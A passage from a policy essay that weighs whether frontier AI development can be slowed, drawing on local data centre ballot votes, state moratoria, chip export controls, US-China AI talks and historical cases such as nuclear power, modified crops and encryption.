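| Advisory vote | Other Illinois communities | Nothing by itself, though officials may follow it |

Developers and property owners who expected to profit lost almost everywhere. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. Because the limits reflect those concerns, they are poorly suited to slowing research. Each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site just under 25 megawatts could hold about 18,000 of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they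 could perform 10^25 operations in a little over two weeks. AI developers now use far larger sites for their biggest models, but a town that wanted to stop dangerous training would not choose 25 megawatts as its limit.

A company can also build in the next town, though it has to find land with enough electricity, apply for new permits and perhaps wait years for a grid connection. Nobody has yet tracked what happened to the projects that these 40 votes affected, and some places had no project to stop. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres.

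A developer whose computing power normally doubles every year would fall about four months behind schedule if local refusals left it with 20 per cent less than it had planned. It might still avoid delaying its next model if it could move a fifth of its chips from serving customers to research. Refusals in a few dozen towns are unlikely to cause even a 20 per cent shortfall, since American companies can choose among thousands of others.

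State moratoria would be harder to avoid. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres, which one research group projects will cost about $3.3 billion. Ending the exemption would make building more expensive but would not stop anyone. If several large states adopted moratoria at once, developers might run short of good sites, much as utilities ran short of places willing to accept a reactor.

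Tobacco is an encouraging precedent for moving from town restrictions to state ones, but cigarette companies often persuaded legislatures to cancel local rules, and data centre developers can try the same.

### If research moves abroad or a rival goes ahead

The data centre votes are a small example of the most serious objection to slowing AI, which is that development can continue elsewhere. Modified crops and reactors spread more slowly in places that restricted them, while people in other places went ahead. That was tolerable because Europeans who disliked modified maize could at least avoid growing it. But an AI system that nobody can control would be dangerous wherever it was built. On this view, a country that slows down gives up its influence over how the system works and faces the same danger slightly later. Researchers can move abroad, and a trained model fits on a few disks. Every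 government would need to cooperate, because a single ambitious one could make the others' restraint pointless.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download were gaining users abroad and worrying officials in Washington. An American developer could argue that a pause would send customers and revenue to the Chinese developers of those models, and so help pay for their research.

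Advocates reply that researchers can move abroad more easily than the computing hardware they need. A few companies, mainly Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. American export rules cover many foreign-made chips because those chips depend on American technology. If the United States capped training at home, it could refuse to license chips for developers that left to escape the cap. At present, however, the November rule exempts qualifying American-owned buyers from the new licence requirements in Malaysia and the other four countries, though the sellers must report those transactions. Officials could remove the exemption without a new statute.

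The sites are also hard to hide. A data centre for the largest models needs as much electricity as a city, takes years to build and is visible in satellite images. An American company could move its offices to another country in a month, but it would have to leave its data centres behind. This makes sudden relocation difficult, but the constraint weakens over a decade, during which another country could build sites and China could learn to make better chips. More efficient training also reduces the size of the site needed.

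Chip controls may make a domestic slowdown safer. If losing chips halved the pace of Chinese development, as Moonshot reportedly fears it would halve its own, the six months that Scher and colleagues thought China might need to catch up would become about a year. Overtaking paused American models could take longer still, because distillation helps a developer copy a stronger model but is little help in building one stronger than any that exists. None of this would delay China by many years, so it supports a short pause better than a long one.

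A longer pause needs an agreement between governments, and statements by the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 made one look slightly more possible. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements from the talks.

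Neither government has said that either country should train less powerful models. Both can promise to keep humans in control and still race, as long as each believes it can stay in control. But the statements do suggest that both governments see some danger, and in Grace's model neither would hold back unless it did. An incident channel could also give each side evidence about accidents in the other's laboratories.

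The chip controls make such an agreement easier to reach because Washington could offer to relax them in return for Chinese limits on training. But they also make it harder, because they give Beijing a reason to think that American talk of safety is an excuse to hold China back. Washington would have trouble persuading China to slow down if it slowed only Chinese research. China objected to the July measures as a threat to global supply chains, and the November rule took effect in the same month as the talks in Shenzhen.

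### Choosing the comparisons

Each of these cases is missing something that would make it a close match for frontier AI.

| Case | What helped restriction | How frontier AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Weak demand, high interest rates and visible accidents | Demand is growing fast, and investors are eager to pay |
| Modified crops | Consumers lost little by refusing them | More than a billion people use AI |
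| Gain-of-function research | Most of the work relied on government grants | Private companies pay for nearly all of it |
| Smoking | Decades of deaths and a harm to bystanders | The worst harm may come without earlier deaths |
| Chip controls | The target was a foreign rival | A slowdown would restrict American companies |
| Local data centre limits | Residents could see the site and the bill | Few people can see or follow a training run |

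Some of the differences favour a slowdown. A reactor could save a utility money for forty years, whereas a frontier model loses much of its value within months, so even a short delay can be costly to its developer. That gives a regulator more power, but it also gives the developer more reason to fight. A cap on future models would also leave today's in use, and people rarely protest to defend a product they have never used. The United States slowed nuclear power in a similar way, by failing to build new reactors while the old ones kept running.

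Either side can find cases that support it. Someone arguing that slowdowns fail could cite encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Programmers published their code in books, companies complained that foreign rivals would take the market, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. But encryption software is more like a finished AI model, which anyone can copy, than a training run, which needs a building full of chips. The choice to compare AI with reactors or with encryption can therefore assume the conclusion in advance.

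A single case can also support both optimism and pessimism about slowing a technology. One government stopped 21 virus projects almost overnight, but it let nearly half of them continue and lifted the pause in three years.

These six cases were chosen because the restrictions succeeded. They show that governments can sometimes slow a valuable technology, but not how often attempts succeed. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list every technology that a serious campaign had tried to restrict, including campaigns that historians forgot because they failed, and count the successes. Baumgartner and colleagues did something like this for lobbying, but nobody has done it for technology restrictions, so any historical success rate an advocate quotes is a guess.
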